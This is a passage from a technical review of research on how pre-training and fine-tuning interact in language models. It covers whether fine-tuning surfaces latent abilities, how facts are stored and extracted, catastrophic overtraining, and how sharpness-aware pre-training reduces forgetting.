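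These explanations lead to different predictions. If fine-tuning brings out skills the model already has, a few examples should be enough, and a network that was not pre-trained should fail. More pre-training should also raise the fine-tuned score, even where the base model's own score is flat. If fine-tuning teaches new skills, scores should keep rising with more examples, and a network that was not pre-trained should do reasonably well. Experiments have confirmed some predictions of each explanation.

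### Progress that few-shot tests miss

Sun and Dredze looked for progress in pre-training that the base model's scores do not show. They report results for eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B, from step 1,000 to the end of pre-training. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each checkpoint on each of four tasks, with 6,000 examples per task. The tasks were summarising news articles (XSum), writing questions, spotting paraphrases, and natural language inference (MNLI), in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They also trained copies on Tülu, a broad mixture of instructions, and tested them on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. In all they used 18 datasets. For the larger Llama 3 8B, they had only enough compute to fine-tune the finished model.

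Before fine-tuning, few-shot scores on some tasks rose early in pre-training and stopped improving after about step 342,000. One of these tasks was HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description. On MNLI, XSum and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), scores stayed flat throughout pre-training, however many examples the prompt contained.

Fine-tuning did little for tasks that had improved during pre-training, even at early checkpoints where the model was still bad at them. It helped a lot on tasks whose scores had stayed flat. The table shows the average change in score from fine-tuning, in points out of 100.

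| Pre-training step | Tasks that improved in pre-training | Tasks that stayed flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +4.8 | +6.2 |
| 18,000 | +4.8 | +14.9 |
| 342,000 | +0.4 | +28.6 |
| 424,000 | +1.0 | +29.7 |
| 505,000 | +3.0 | +30.4 |
| 592,000 | +2.7 | +29.7 |
| 738,000 | +2.1 | +26.4 |
| Final model | −0.5 | +29.0 |

Sun and Dredze write that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning, but their figures support this only for the tasks that improved in pre-training, where the gains are small anyway. On the tasks whose base scores barely moved, the gain grew almost fivefold by step 424,000 and then stayed at about that level, so the final scores rose too. Pre-training was therefore improving the model on these tasks in ways that few-shot tests could not detect.

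The final base model scored 0% on MNLI when it wrote out its answer. When Sun and Dredze instead compared the probabilities it gave to the three labels, it scored 32.7%, so removing the problem of format only raised it to about chance. After fine-tuning it scored 79.2%. The 6,000 fine-tuning examples can't explain that gain by themselves, because the same amount of fine-tuning added only about six points on the flat tasks at step 1,000. Pre-training seems to have made MNLI much easier to learn without making the model able to do it.

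Leaked test data probably doesn't explain why scores improved during pre-training on some datasets but not others. The datasets with improved scores do not appear in OLMo's training text, while scores on MNLI and XSum, which are more likely to have leaked, did not change.

Sun and Dredze also compared question layouts on the OLMo checkpoints, as they had for Llama. At early checkpoints, scores depended heavily on whether the question's layout matched the one used in fine-tuning. Later checkpoints did about as well with a plain instruction, although their fine-tuning examples had not contained one. They conclude that fine-tuning teaches the model how to format a response, while more pre-training makes it better at following instructions.

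They also suggest that a developer with a small budget could stop pre-training early, since the fine-tuned scores stopped improving at roughly the same point as the few-shot scores on other tasks. With a single model of 1 billion parameters, that match could be a coincidence. The dip to 26.4 at step 738,000 and the recovery to 29.0 in the final model also suggest that differences of two or three points are noise. (The same fine-tuning made the models worse at some tasks unlike the one they trained on, which is a separate cost.)

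### Fine-tuning as a preview of larger models

If pre-training makes a task gradually easier to learn, fine-tuning a weak model might show what a later, stronger model will do without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They studied emergence, in which models score no better than chance on a test until pre-training reaches a certain scale, and then start to improve. Some argue that emergence is an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring, but Snell and colleagues still saw it on two tests when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer.

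They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and described each checkpoint by its pre-training loss $L$. They then modelled the score on a task as

$$\text{score} = A\cdot\max(E-L,\;0)+B$$

Here $B$ is the score at chance, $E$ is the loss below which the model beats chance, and $A$ is how fast the score rises as the loss falls below $E$. Suppose chance is 25%, $A$ is 100 points per unit of loss, and $E$ is 1.8 with few-shot prompting and 2.0 after fine-tuning. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.9 scores 25% when prompted and 35% after fine-tuning. One with a loss of 1.7 scores 35% when prompted and 55% after fine-tuning.

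Snell and colleagues found this kind of shift on all four of their main tests, which covered exam questions (MMLU), grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), commonsense questions and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. Fine-tuning moved the starting point $E$ towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. Models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss also scored about the same after fine-tuning. (As Qi and colleagues found, this doesn't always hold when only one of the models has finished its training schedule.)

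The shift was regular enough for them to extrapolate. They fine-tuned only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, on subsets of the data that often went down to a few hundred examples, and fitted $E$ as a function of the number of examples $D$:

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

They then set $D$ to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt to forecast the loss at which larger models will pass the test from a prompt alone. The checkpoints used for the forecast all scored at or near chance when prompted. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models later passed all four tests at losses within 0.1 of the forecast.

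On MMLU, forecasts worked for models trained with 4.3 times as much compute. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for grammar and 1.9 times for commonsense questions. Snell and colleagues contrast these short ranges with forecasts for models with 1,000 times as much compute, made for tasks on which existing models already beat chance. Their boldest forecast was for APPS, a hard programming test on which no version of Llama 2 solved more than 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 with about 325 billion parameters would start to solve it, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test the prediction.

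A weaker model needs more fine-tuning data to reach the point that a stronger model reaches from a prompt. This trade-off between pre-training and examples makes it hard to distinguish an ability that a model has but doesn't show from one that it lacks but can learn quickly. Snell and colleagues tried other ways of shifting the threshold and found that changing the weights was important, but they could not tell whether fine-tuning surfaces a latent ability or speeds up a change that pre-training would have made later.

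### Facts that fine-tuning cannot reach

Knowledge of facts is easier to study than skill, because researchers can invent the facts and control every training sentence that mentions them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography from templates. They trained a small language model (124 million parameters) from scratch on the biographies alone. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

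With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact in a biography more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer nearly every question about them. It answered 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly, although it had memorised their biographies equally well. Much of that 9.7% came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time because they always came directly after the name.

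Allen-Zhu and Li tried models of up to 682 million parameters and up to 1,350 passes through the text, but saw no improvement. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, barely helped, so the model had not simply forgotten the facts during fine-tuning.

Changing the pre-training text did help:

| Pre-training text for each person | Correct answers about people outside the fine-tuning set |
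|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies with different wording, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pre-trained network and trained nearly linear probes to read each fact from its hidden state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, a probe's accuracy at identifying the employer was only 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had in effect learned that someone with this birth date, university and subject works at this company. A question gives only the person's name, so it lacks the details the model needs to recall the employer. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could read all six facts almost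 perfectly right after the name.

The order of training also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pre-training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even with only one biography per person. It learned from the questions first and only later connected the answers to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. Questions made up 80% of that mixture, far more than in ordinary pre-training. An easier remedy is to have a small model rewrite important documents in several ways before pre-training. Rewriting may not need to cover everyone, because including varied biographies of some people also raised accuracy for people with only one.

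This outcome doesn't fit either side of the dispute well. The facts were in the weights, but no fine-tuning setting brought them out. Well-known facts appear on the internet in many wordings, so the problem should mostly affect rare facts. *Facts in Stats* (2025), which uses similar controlled pre-training, describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pre-training text. The model learned each fact through many small updates, which faded unless the text repeated it.

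Mehri and Schütze (2026) looked for the same effect in real models in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations that models had learned in pre-training, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on the new labels for some places, presented as part of an invented novel so that the model would not learn false facts about the world. The training data never mentioned continents. Then they asked about places left out of the fine-tuning. A model that has learned the label "crab" for Paris can label Munich correctly only if it uses its own knowledge that both are in Europe.

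All eleven models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, learned the fine-tuning examples perfectly, but how well they handled the remaining places varied between relations. Mehri and Schütze compared this with two measurements from before fine-tuning: how often the model gave the correct original answer, and how well a linear probe could read that answer from the model's internal representation of the place. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with later performance at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the model's accuracy on the original answers, the number of answers, the number of fine-tuning examples and how often the places occur in pre-training text.

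Mehri and Schütze also checked where the models' errors might have come from. If a model labelled Munich "zebra", they translated the label back to "Asia". These wrong answers were more often among the probe's top guesses than among the model's own top answers before fine-tuning. They call facts that a model can build on *active*, and facts that it can recall but not build on *inert*. Their evidence is a correlation across relations, since they did not make a relation easier to read and then check whether fine-tuning improved. But it agrees with the results on biographies, where Allen-Zhu and Li did control the pre-training text.

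Fine-tuning clearly taught the new labels, because nothing in pre-training connects Europe with crabs. But how widely the model applied them depended on how it had stored the old fact during pre-training.

### How far fine-tuning gets without pre-training

Hassid and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, a network that starts from random weights and goes straight to SFT. They used the architecture of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, at sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At each size they compared a network with random weights to the released base model, which its developers had pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. Both went through the same SFT on about 100 billion tokens of either maths or programming problems with worked solutions. They also tested versions that were first pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of what the base models were trained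 on.

These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter models, as the average percentage of correct answers over ten tries per question:

| Model | MATH-500 (school maths) | Competition maths | LiveCodeBench V5 (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, strict answer format | 13.6 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Base model, relaxed answer format | 56.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| SFT only, no pre-training | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
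| Short pre-training, then SFT | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pre-training, then SFT | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

A network that had never been trained on general text solved 51% of the programming problems, while one with full pre-training solved 60.3%. If fine-tuning only brought out existing abilities, the first network should have solved almost none.

The two rows for the base model show that its score can depend heavily on how answers are marked. Strict scoring counts a maths answer only if the model puts it in a box, as the prompt asks. Relaxed scoring uses a program to search the whole output for a final answer. On MATH-500, relaxed scoring raised the base model's score from 13.6% to 56.5%, so about half of its apparent failures were due to format. On competition maths and programming, it changed scores by only a few points. In these results, the superficial alignment hypothesis describes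 school maths fairly well but competitive programming badly.

The results also show that there is no general way to divide the gains between pre-training and SFT. On the programming test, the scores for pre-training alone (8.8) and SFT alone (51.0) add up to almost exactly the score for both (60.3). On competition maths, the two scores add up to 33.3, but a model with both stages gets 44.8, so each stage makes the other more useful. On MATH-500, the two scores add up to more than 100, so the stages must partly teach the same thing.

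The short pre-training run closed between 25% and 84% of the gap to full pre-training in most configurations. It helped most on competition maths with the 14-billion-parameter model. The 10 billion tokens included no text chosen for maths or code, so Hassid and colleagues suspect that the run mainly gave the network better starting weights and a basic command of language. The run made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse on every test, and they do not explain why.

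This result doesn't show that pre-training barely matters. The "fine-tuning" was next-token training on 100 billion tokens, as many as Chen and colleagues used for Codex, so the network in effect pre-trained on a narrow subject. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote or checked the solutions, so the network learned from text that depended on other models' pre-training. Hassid and colleagues note that maths and competitive programming need little knowledge of the world, which favours a network without pre-training. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, and accept that reinforcement learning still needs pre-training.

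Models trained on maths or programming also solved almost no problems in the other subject, even with full pre-training. The 14-billion-parameter base model got 56.5% on MATH-500 with relaxed scoring, but after SFT on code it got 0.1%. Part of that fall may again be due to format, since a model fine-tuned only on programming solutions may answer a maths question with a program. Either way, SFT on one subject did not bring out what the base model could do in the other.

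In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) find that pre-training also gives an advantage in language models that turn random noise into text rather than predicting one token after another. After the same fine-tuning on up to 65 billion tokens of simple maths problems, pre-trained models of every size scored well above models that started from random weights. More pre-training also helped. Accuracy was still rising at the end, so the gap might have shrunk with more fine-tuning.

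### Counting the bits

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis usually argue from the small number of examples, or the small number of changed weights, that adapting a model takes. Critics reply that scores often keep rising as the number of examples grows. Both observations can be correct. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a common measure for them, the length of the shortest computer program that makes a model reach a given score. They call it task complexity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define it as

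$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ using } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

The program can use the model, but only the extra instructions count toward its length. If a short program is enough, the model already had most of what the task needs. On this definition, the hypothesis is that with a pre-trained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. The critics' finding also fits, because a higher target score can need a much longer program.

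Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the best ones for each length. Some contain a prompt with examples, some contain a small training set and fine-tune the model on it before it answers, and others contain LoRA weights or a complete new set of weights. The researchers use the model itself to compress the text in a program. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/4 takes two bits to store, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, so text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits. The program's length also includes the Python script, but not the software libraries it uses.

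A very short program can greatly raise a base model's score. On GSM8K maths problems, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. In programs built on prompts or small training sets, the script alone takes up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits, so the information about maths was probably no more than about 1,500 bits. Longer programs added less. The same model reached 78.4% with a 151-kilobyte program, and no program the researchers tried did substantially better.

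Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small training sets among the medium-length ones, and LoRA among the longest. This explains some of the earlier disagreement, since researchers who favoured prompting, training on few examples or training few parameters were each studying a different range of program lengths.

SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, shows what post-training adds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared the network right after pre-training with the same network after all of its post-training:

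| SmolLM3 | Best score on GSM8K | Best score on IFEval | Program length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 58.4% | 49.6% | On GSM8K, scores levelled off only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| After post-training | 82.8% | 70.5% | Little change beyond 10⁴ bits (about a kilobyte) |

Getting the best GSM8K score from the pre-trained SmolLM3 took a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is about the size of the whole network (3 billion parameters at 16 bits each), so it meant replacing the weights completely. After post-training, the program could be millions of times shorter. The best score was also higher, by 24 points on GSM8K and 21 on IFEval, so post-training seems to have added something as well as making existing ability easier to reach. But 58.4% is only the highest score the researchers got from the pre-trained model, and a better method of adapting it might get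 more.

The pre-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed much less, reaching its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, with about 5 × 10⁶ bits, or some 600 kilobytes. Because the two models differ so much, neither figure can be taken as the amount of information that post-training supplies in general.

Another problem is that the developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. A model already trained on such problems needs almost no further instructions, whether or not it has gained a general skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop in program length, and they tested two more tasks to check.

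Their results from random weights also seem to contradict those of Hassid and colleagues. Without pre-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen network reached 79.2% on the harder MATH-500. The amount of fine-tuning data probably explains most of the difference. The GSM8K training set is about 4 megabytes after compression, while Hassid and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, which is hundreds of gigabytes of text. Fine-tuning on megabytes of examples depends almost entirely on what the model learned in pre-training, but hundreds of gigabytes can teach a narrow skill nearly from scratch. Developers' post-training runs are now approaching that scale.

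## Can more pre-training make the final model worse?

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold what a model learned in pre-training, so it can damage old abilities while adding new ones. If longer pre-training also makes the weights easier to damage, a better base model can become a worse finished model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases of this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* and named it *catastrophic overtraining*. Past a certain number of tokens, extra pre-training still improves the base model but makes it perform worse after fine-tuning. Random noise added to the weights can have the same effect as fine-tuning.

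### The drop in OLMo-1B

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, saved between about 40 billion and 3.1 trillion tokens into its pre-training. They fine-tuned copies of each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of 180,000 instructions with preferred answers. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that gave the best instruction following, as measured by AlpacaEval. In this test, a stronger language model compares the fine-tuned model's answer to each instruction with a fixed reference model's answer, and the score is how often it picks the fine-tuned model's. They also ran general tests of reasoning and common sense, which had little to do with the fine-tuning data.

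Before fine-tuning, scores on the general tests rose with every extension of pre-training. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens was about 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. It only matched the checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training had not improved the fine-tuned model's scores. On both this dataset and Tülu, the decline began beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens.

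They also turned the checkpoints into models that answer questions about images, using LLaVA, which first trains a connector between a vision network and the language model and then fine-tunes the whole on instructions paired with images. More pre-training kept improving the average score on five image tests, but the checkpoints with more pre-training lost more of their earlier ability on text-only tests. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, the loss was large enough that the later checkpoint ended up worse than an earlier one.

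The OLMo-1B result calls for caution on its own. Only one of the six checkpoints is beyond 2.4 trillion tokens, so the evidence for a decline is a single point from a single pre-training run. Springer and colleagues averaged over three fine-tuning runs, which reduces the randomness from fine-tuning but not the jumps between neighbouring checkpoints that Nishida and colleagues found. Sun and Dredze also saw fine-tuning gains dip at the late checkpoint, step 738,000, but the dip had mostly disappeared in the final model.

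The learning rate is a bigger problem. All six checkpoints come from a single run, the shortcut that Qi and colleagues distrust, so the later ones may differ from the earlier ones because of a lower learning rate as well as more text. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this and trained small models from scratch to remove the problem.

### Noise, fine-tuning and the U-shaped curve

Springer and colleagues trained the small models, which had 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on budgets from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They did a separate run for each size and budget, with a learning rate that fell to zero by the end of the run. For the 30-million-parameter model, the largest budget is about 4,300 tokens per parameter, somewhat more than OLMo-1B had.

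Springer and colleagues began with a simple change, adding a small random number to every weight in a model. They scaled the noise to the typical size of each layer's weights before training, so that every model got the same amount. Then they measured perplexity on web text that the model had not seen. At every noise level, perplexity rose more in models that had more pre-training. They call this *progressive sensitivity*.

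Catastrophic overtraining follows when the growing damage overtakes the improvement in the base model. These invented numbers show how:

| Pre-training budget (billion tokens) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the base model | 50 | 44 | 41 | 40 |
| Rise caused by weak noise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Perplexity after weak noise | 51 | 46 | 45 | 48 |
| Perplexity after noise that does three times the damage | 53 | 50 | 53 | 64 |

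The base model improves at every step, but by less each time, while the damage doubles. Perplexity after the noise therefore falls and then rises. With stronger noise, it starts rising earlier, at 16 billion tokens instead of 32 billion. Springer and colleagues measured the same pattern in their real models.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights less randomly than noise does, so they repeated the test by fine-tuning on ten datasets, which included sentiment, question answering, maths text and Python code. They first held the learning rate fixed. How far fine-tuning moved the weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pre-training, so a fixed rate moved every model's weights about the same distance. The curves were again U-shaped, and at higher learning rates they began to rise after less pre-training. At the highest rates, even performance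 on the fine-tuning task got worse beyond some amount of pre-training.

In practice, developers choose the learning rate that works best on the new task, and that choice can hide or reveal the harm from longer pre-training. Springer and colleagues describe three cases. If the best rate stays the same as pre-training gets longer, both the new task and the old abilities eventually get worse. If the best rate falls slowly, the new task keeps improving while the old abilities decline. If it falls quickly, the smaller updates make up for the model's extra sensitivity, and both improve.

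Their small models showed a mixture of these. They reported results for six datasets, using the best learning rate for each. With long pre-training, perplexity on the fine-tuning task got worse for two of the six, both classification tasks, and perplexity on web text got worse for four, including the maths and code datasets. A learning rate below the best one could delay the decline, but the model would then learn the new task less well.

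### A network simple enough to solve

To show why sensitivity might grow, Springer and colleagues analysed a network that learns a fixed $d \times d$ matrix instead of language. The network is the product of two matrices, $W_1W_2$, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between that product and the target matrix. The target can be split into components of different strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots > \sigma_d$ (its singular values), which stand in for features.

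Earlier work had shown that if training starts from very small weights, such a network learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes its whole contribution to the loss, which is $\sigma^2$. Longer pre-training therefore always lowers the loss, but by less with each new feature.

Now add independent noise of size $\gamma$ (its standard deviation) to every entry of both matrices. The network stores a feature of strength $\sigma$ as $\sqrt{\sigma}$ in each matrix, and when it multiplies the matrices, the $\sqrt{\sigma}$ in one amplifies the noise in the other. The noise in the first matrix adds $d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the expected loss, and the noise in the second adds the same again. (Noise multiplied by noise also adds something, but that amount is the same however many features the network has learned.) A feature the network hasn't learned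 has nothing stored in either matrix, so it amplifies no noise. Learning a feature therefore changes the loss after noise by

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

Take a network with $d = 100$ and noise of $\gamma = 0.05$, so that $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$:

| Feature strength σ | Loss removed by learning the feature | Loss added by amplified noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
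| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | +0.06 |

The strong feature is worth learning even though noise will damage it. The weak feature helps the base model slightly but makes the model worse after noise. The model learns stronger features first, so once it reaches features weaker than 0.5, each new one raises the loss after noise. Doubling the noise to $\gamma = 0.1$ raises the threshold to 2.0, so even the feature of strength 1.0 does harm. This is why larger changes make the loss after noise start rising earlier in training.

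In the fine-tuning version, the network goes on to learn a second matrix whose features have the same directions but different strengths. A feature that pre-training never reached stays at zero during fine-tuning. Every feature that pre-training did reach moves from its old strength $\sigma$ to its new strength $s$, independently of the others. On the original task, the feature then contributes an error of $(s-\sigma)^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ if pre-training had stopped before learning it. Learning it therefore changes the final loss on the original task by

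$$(s-\sigma)^2 - \sigma^2 = s\,(s-2\sigma)$$

This is positive whenever fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength. A feature with $\sigma = 0.3$ lowers the final loss by 0.05 if the new task requires a strength of 0.5, but raises it by 0.40 if the new task requires 1.0. Weak, late features are again the most likely to do harm, because a small increase doubles them. Springer and colleagues prove that if the new task requires every feature beyond some point to be several times as strong as before (four times, in the formal version), each further feature makes the fine-tuned network worse at the original task. They call the decline inevitable in that case. The theorem doesn't apply if the new task resembles the old one.

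They also add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained network. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, a feature settles at $(s+\lambda\sigma)/(1+\lambda)$ instead of $s$. In the example with $\sigma = 0.3$ and $s = 1.0$, a penalty of $\lambda = 2$ stops the feature at about 0.53. Its error on the original task is then 0.05, less than the 0.09 it would be if the network had never learned the feature, so the extra pre-training helps again. However, the penalty raises the error on the new task from zero to 0.22.

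In this network, a feature that starts at zero stays at zero. The new task can therefore use only features learned in pre-training, so more pre-training always helps the new task. This fits the image experiment, where the new skill kept improving while the old ones declined. It doesn't explain why OLMo-1B got worse at following instructions, which fine-tuning was meant to teach.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

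The linear network shows how sensitivity could grow, but researchers can't list the features of a real language model and their strengths. They can instead measure its *sharpness*, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change. If the loss is a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, the base model sits near the bottom of a valley. A small change in the wrong direction raises the loss much more in a narrow valley than in a wide one.

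Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write this as an approximation:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{distance moved})^2 \times \text{curvature}$$

Forgetting is the rise in pre-training loss caused by fine-tuning, and curvature is how sharply that loss curves in the direction fine-tuning moves the weights. The slope drops out because it is almost zero after a long pre-training run. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 2 units and the curvature is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.2. With four times the curvature, the loss rises by 0.8, and fine-tuning would have to move the weights only half as far to bring the rise back to 0.2. In the terms used by Springer and colleagues, the best learning rate has to at least halve each time the curvature quadruples to protect the old abilities.

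The formula is accurate only for small moves, and the two groups disagree about how it fails for large ones. Springer and colleagues found that the true loss in models of 30 million parameters was much higher than the formula predicted, and concluded that curvature alone doesn't explain the damage. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models of 60 million parameters on code and found that the formula usually predicted too much forgetting, particularly with high fine-tuning rates and long pre-training. Differences in data and measurement may explain the disagreement. Either way, curvature gives only a rough estimate of how much a model will forget.

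One possible reason that sharpness grows during pre-training is the learning rate. In a simple valley with curvature $a$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta a$. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last and the weights leave the valley. The limit on curvature is therefore 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at a rate of 0.01. In experiments with plain gradient descent, networks tend to drift towards sharper regions until they reach this limit and then hover around it. When developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, they raise the limit, and the model can settle into a narrower valley.

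Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for this in real language models. Computing the sharpness of a large model is impractical, so they estimated it by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In checkpoints from five models, this estimate rose over pre-training. Two of these models, Apertus (8 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 (3 billion), were trained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run and fell only at the end. In both, the estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, even though the number of tokens kept growing, and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall.

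Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints of these models for a fixed number of steps. In SmolLM3, both forgetting and the change in the model's internal representations jumped at the point in pre-training where the learning rate began to fall. They conclude that learning-rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives catastrophic overtraining, but they note that their evidence is only about timing and can't prove cause.

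Learning rate decay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Every small model that Springer and colleagues trained finished with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained for longer were more sensitive. Watts and colleagues found that curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose with the token budget when every run followed the same kind of schedule. Longer runs do contain more steps at low learning rates, which might reconcile these results with those of Rofin and colleagues, but that is a guess.

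### How the fine-tuning learning rate affects forgetting

A low learning rate late in pre-training makes a model easier to damage, but a low rate in fine-tuning does less damage. Although smaller steps move the weights less, a model trained with small steps can take more of them, so Rofin and colleagues compared models that had reached the same training loss on the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned four base models of about 1 billion parameters (two versions of OLMo, one Hubble model and one Gemma model) on Anthropic-HH. At equal training loss, the models fine-tuned with higher rates scored lower on six general tests.

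They explain this by comparing how much each fine-tuning step lowers the loss with how far it moves the model from its starting point. They measured this drift as the angle between the main directions in the network's internal representations before and after fine-tuning. Within a single update, drift grew in proportion to the size of the step, but each increase in size lowered the loss by less than the one before. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and causes 1 unit of drift, and a step twice as large lowers it by 0.15 and causes 2 units. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three small steps, with 3 units of drift, or two large ones, with 4. Later checkpoints, which were sharper, behaved as though the fine-tuning rate had been raised, overshooting more often and drifting more per step.

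They recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task. Their experiments can't identify that rate, because they matched models on training loss and didn't measure how well each one handled new instructions.

### Pre-training for a flatter model

If sharpness makes a base model fragile, developers could pre-train a flatter one, even if the base model itself scores somewhat lower. Watts and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, in more than 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. Their models had 20, 60 and 150 million parameters and were trained on up to 192 billion tokens.

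Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the most direct way to steer training towards weights where the loss is also low at nearby points. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance to a point where the loss is higher and calculates the downhill direction there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them in that direction. This takes about twice as much computing power because each step needs two gradient calculations.

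Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns each loss calculation into a change in the weights). They pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with each method, then fine-tuned them on StarCoder, a dataset of program code. When the two models had reached the same loss on the code, the pre-training loss had risen by about 0.5 in the AdamW model and about 0.1 in the SAM model, which is 80% less forgetting. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pre-training. It was smallest when the models were fine-tuned on Tülu 3, which they think is because that dataset's text most resembles the pre-training data.

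SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even when both had the same pre-training loss. This suggests that SAM's benefit didn't come simply from slowing training down, as stopping early would, although SAM often gave a slightly worse base model. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pre-training loss fell below a certain level, while the SAM models kept improving over the whole range tested.

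The other two methods only change the learning rate. Raising its peak reduced forgetting up to the highest value Watts and colleagues tried, which was ten times the peak that gave the best base model. Shortening the final decay also helped. The best base model came from a decay that lasted 20% of training, but the model that kept the most after fine-tuning had a decay of only 5%. Both results fit Rofin and colleagues' account, and they are stronger evidence for it because Watts and colleagues deliberately changed the schedule and measured the effect.

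Using SAM for a whole large run would take a lot of extra compute, so Watts and colleagues used it for only the last stage. They took OLMo 2 1B, already pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, and gave it 50 billion tokens of mid-training, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The resulting models averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on ten tests. The researchers then fine-tuned both models to the same loss on new data and measured how far the average fell. With SAM, it fell 31% less after training on MetaMath (maths problems), 22% less after another maths dataset and 35% less after Tülu 3. For MusicPile, a collection about music, the paper's results section reports a gain from SAM, but its conclusion reports none.

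They also compressed both models by storing each weight in 4 bits, which rounds the weights and so disturbs the model without any fine-tuning. The AdamW model's average fell to 38.9 and the SAM model's to 40.6, so the SAM model's drop was 40% smaller. About four-fifths of the difference between the averages came from the maths problems of GSM8K, where the compressed AdamW model scored 21.6 and the compressed SAM model 35.2. The two models were close on the other nine tests.

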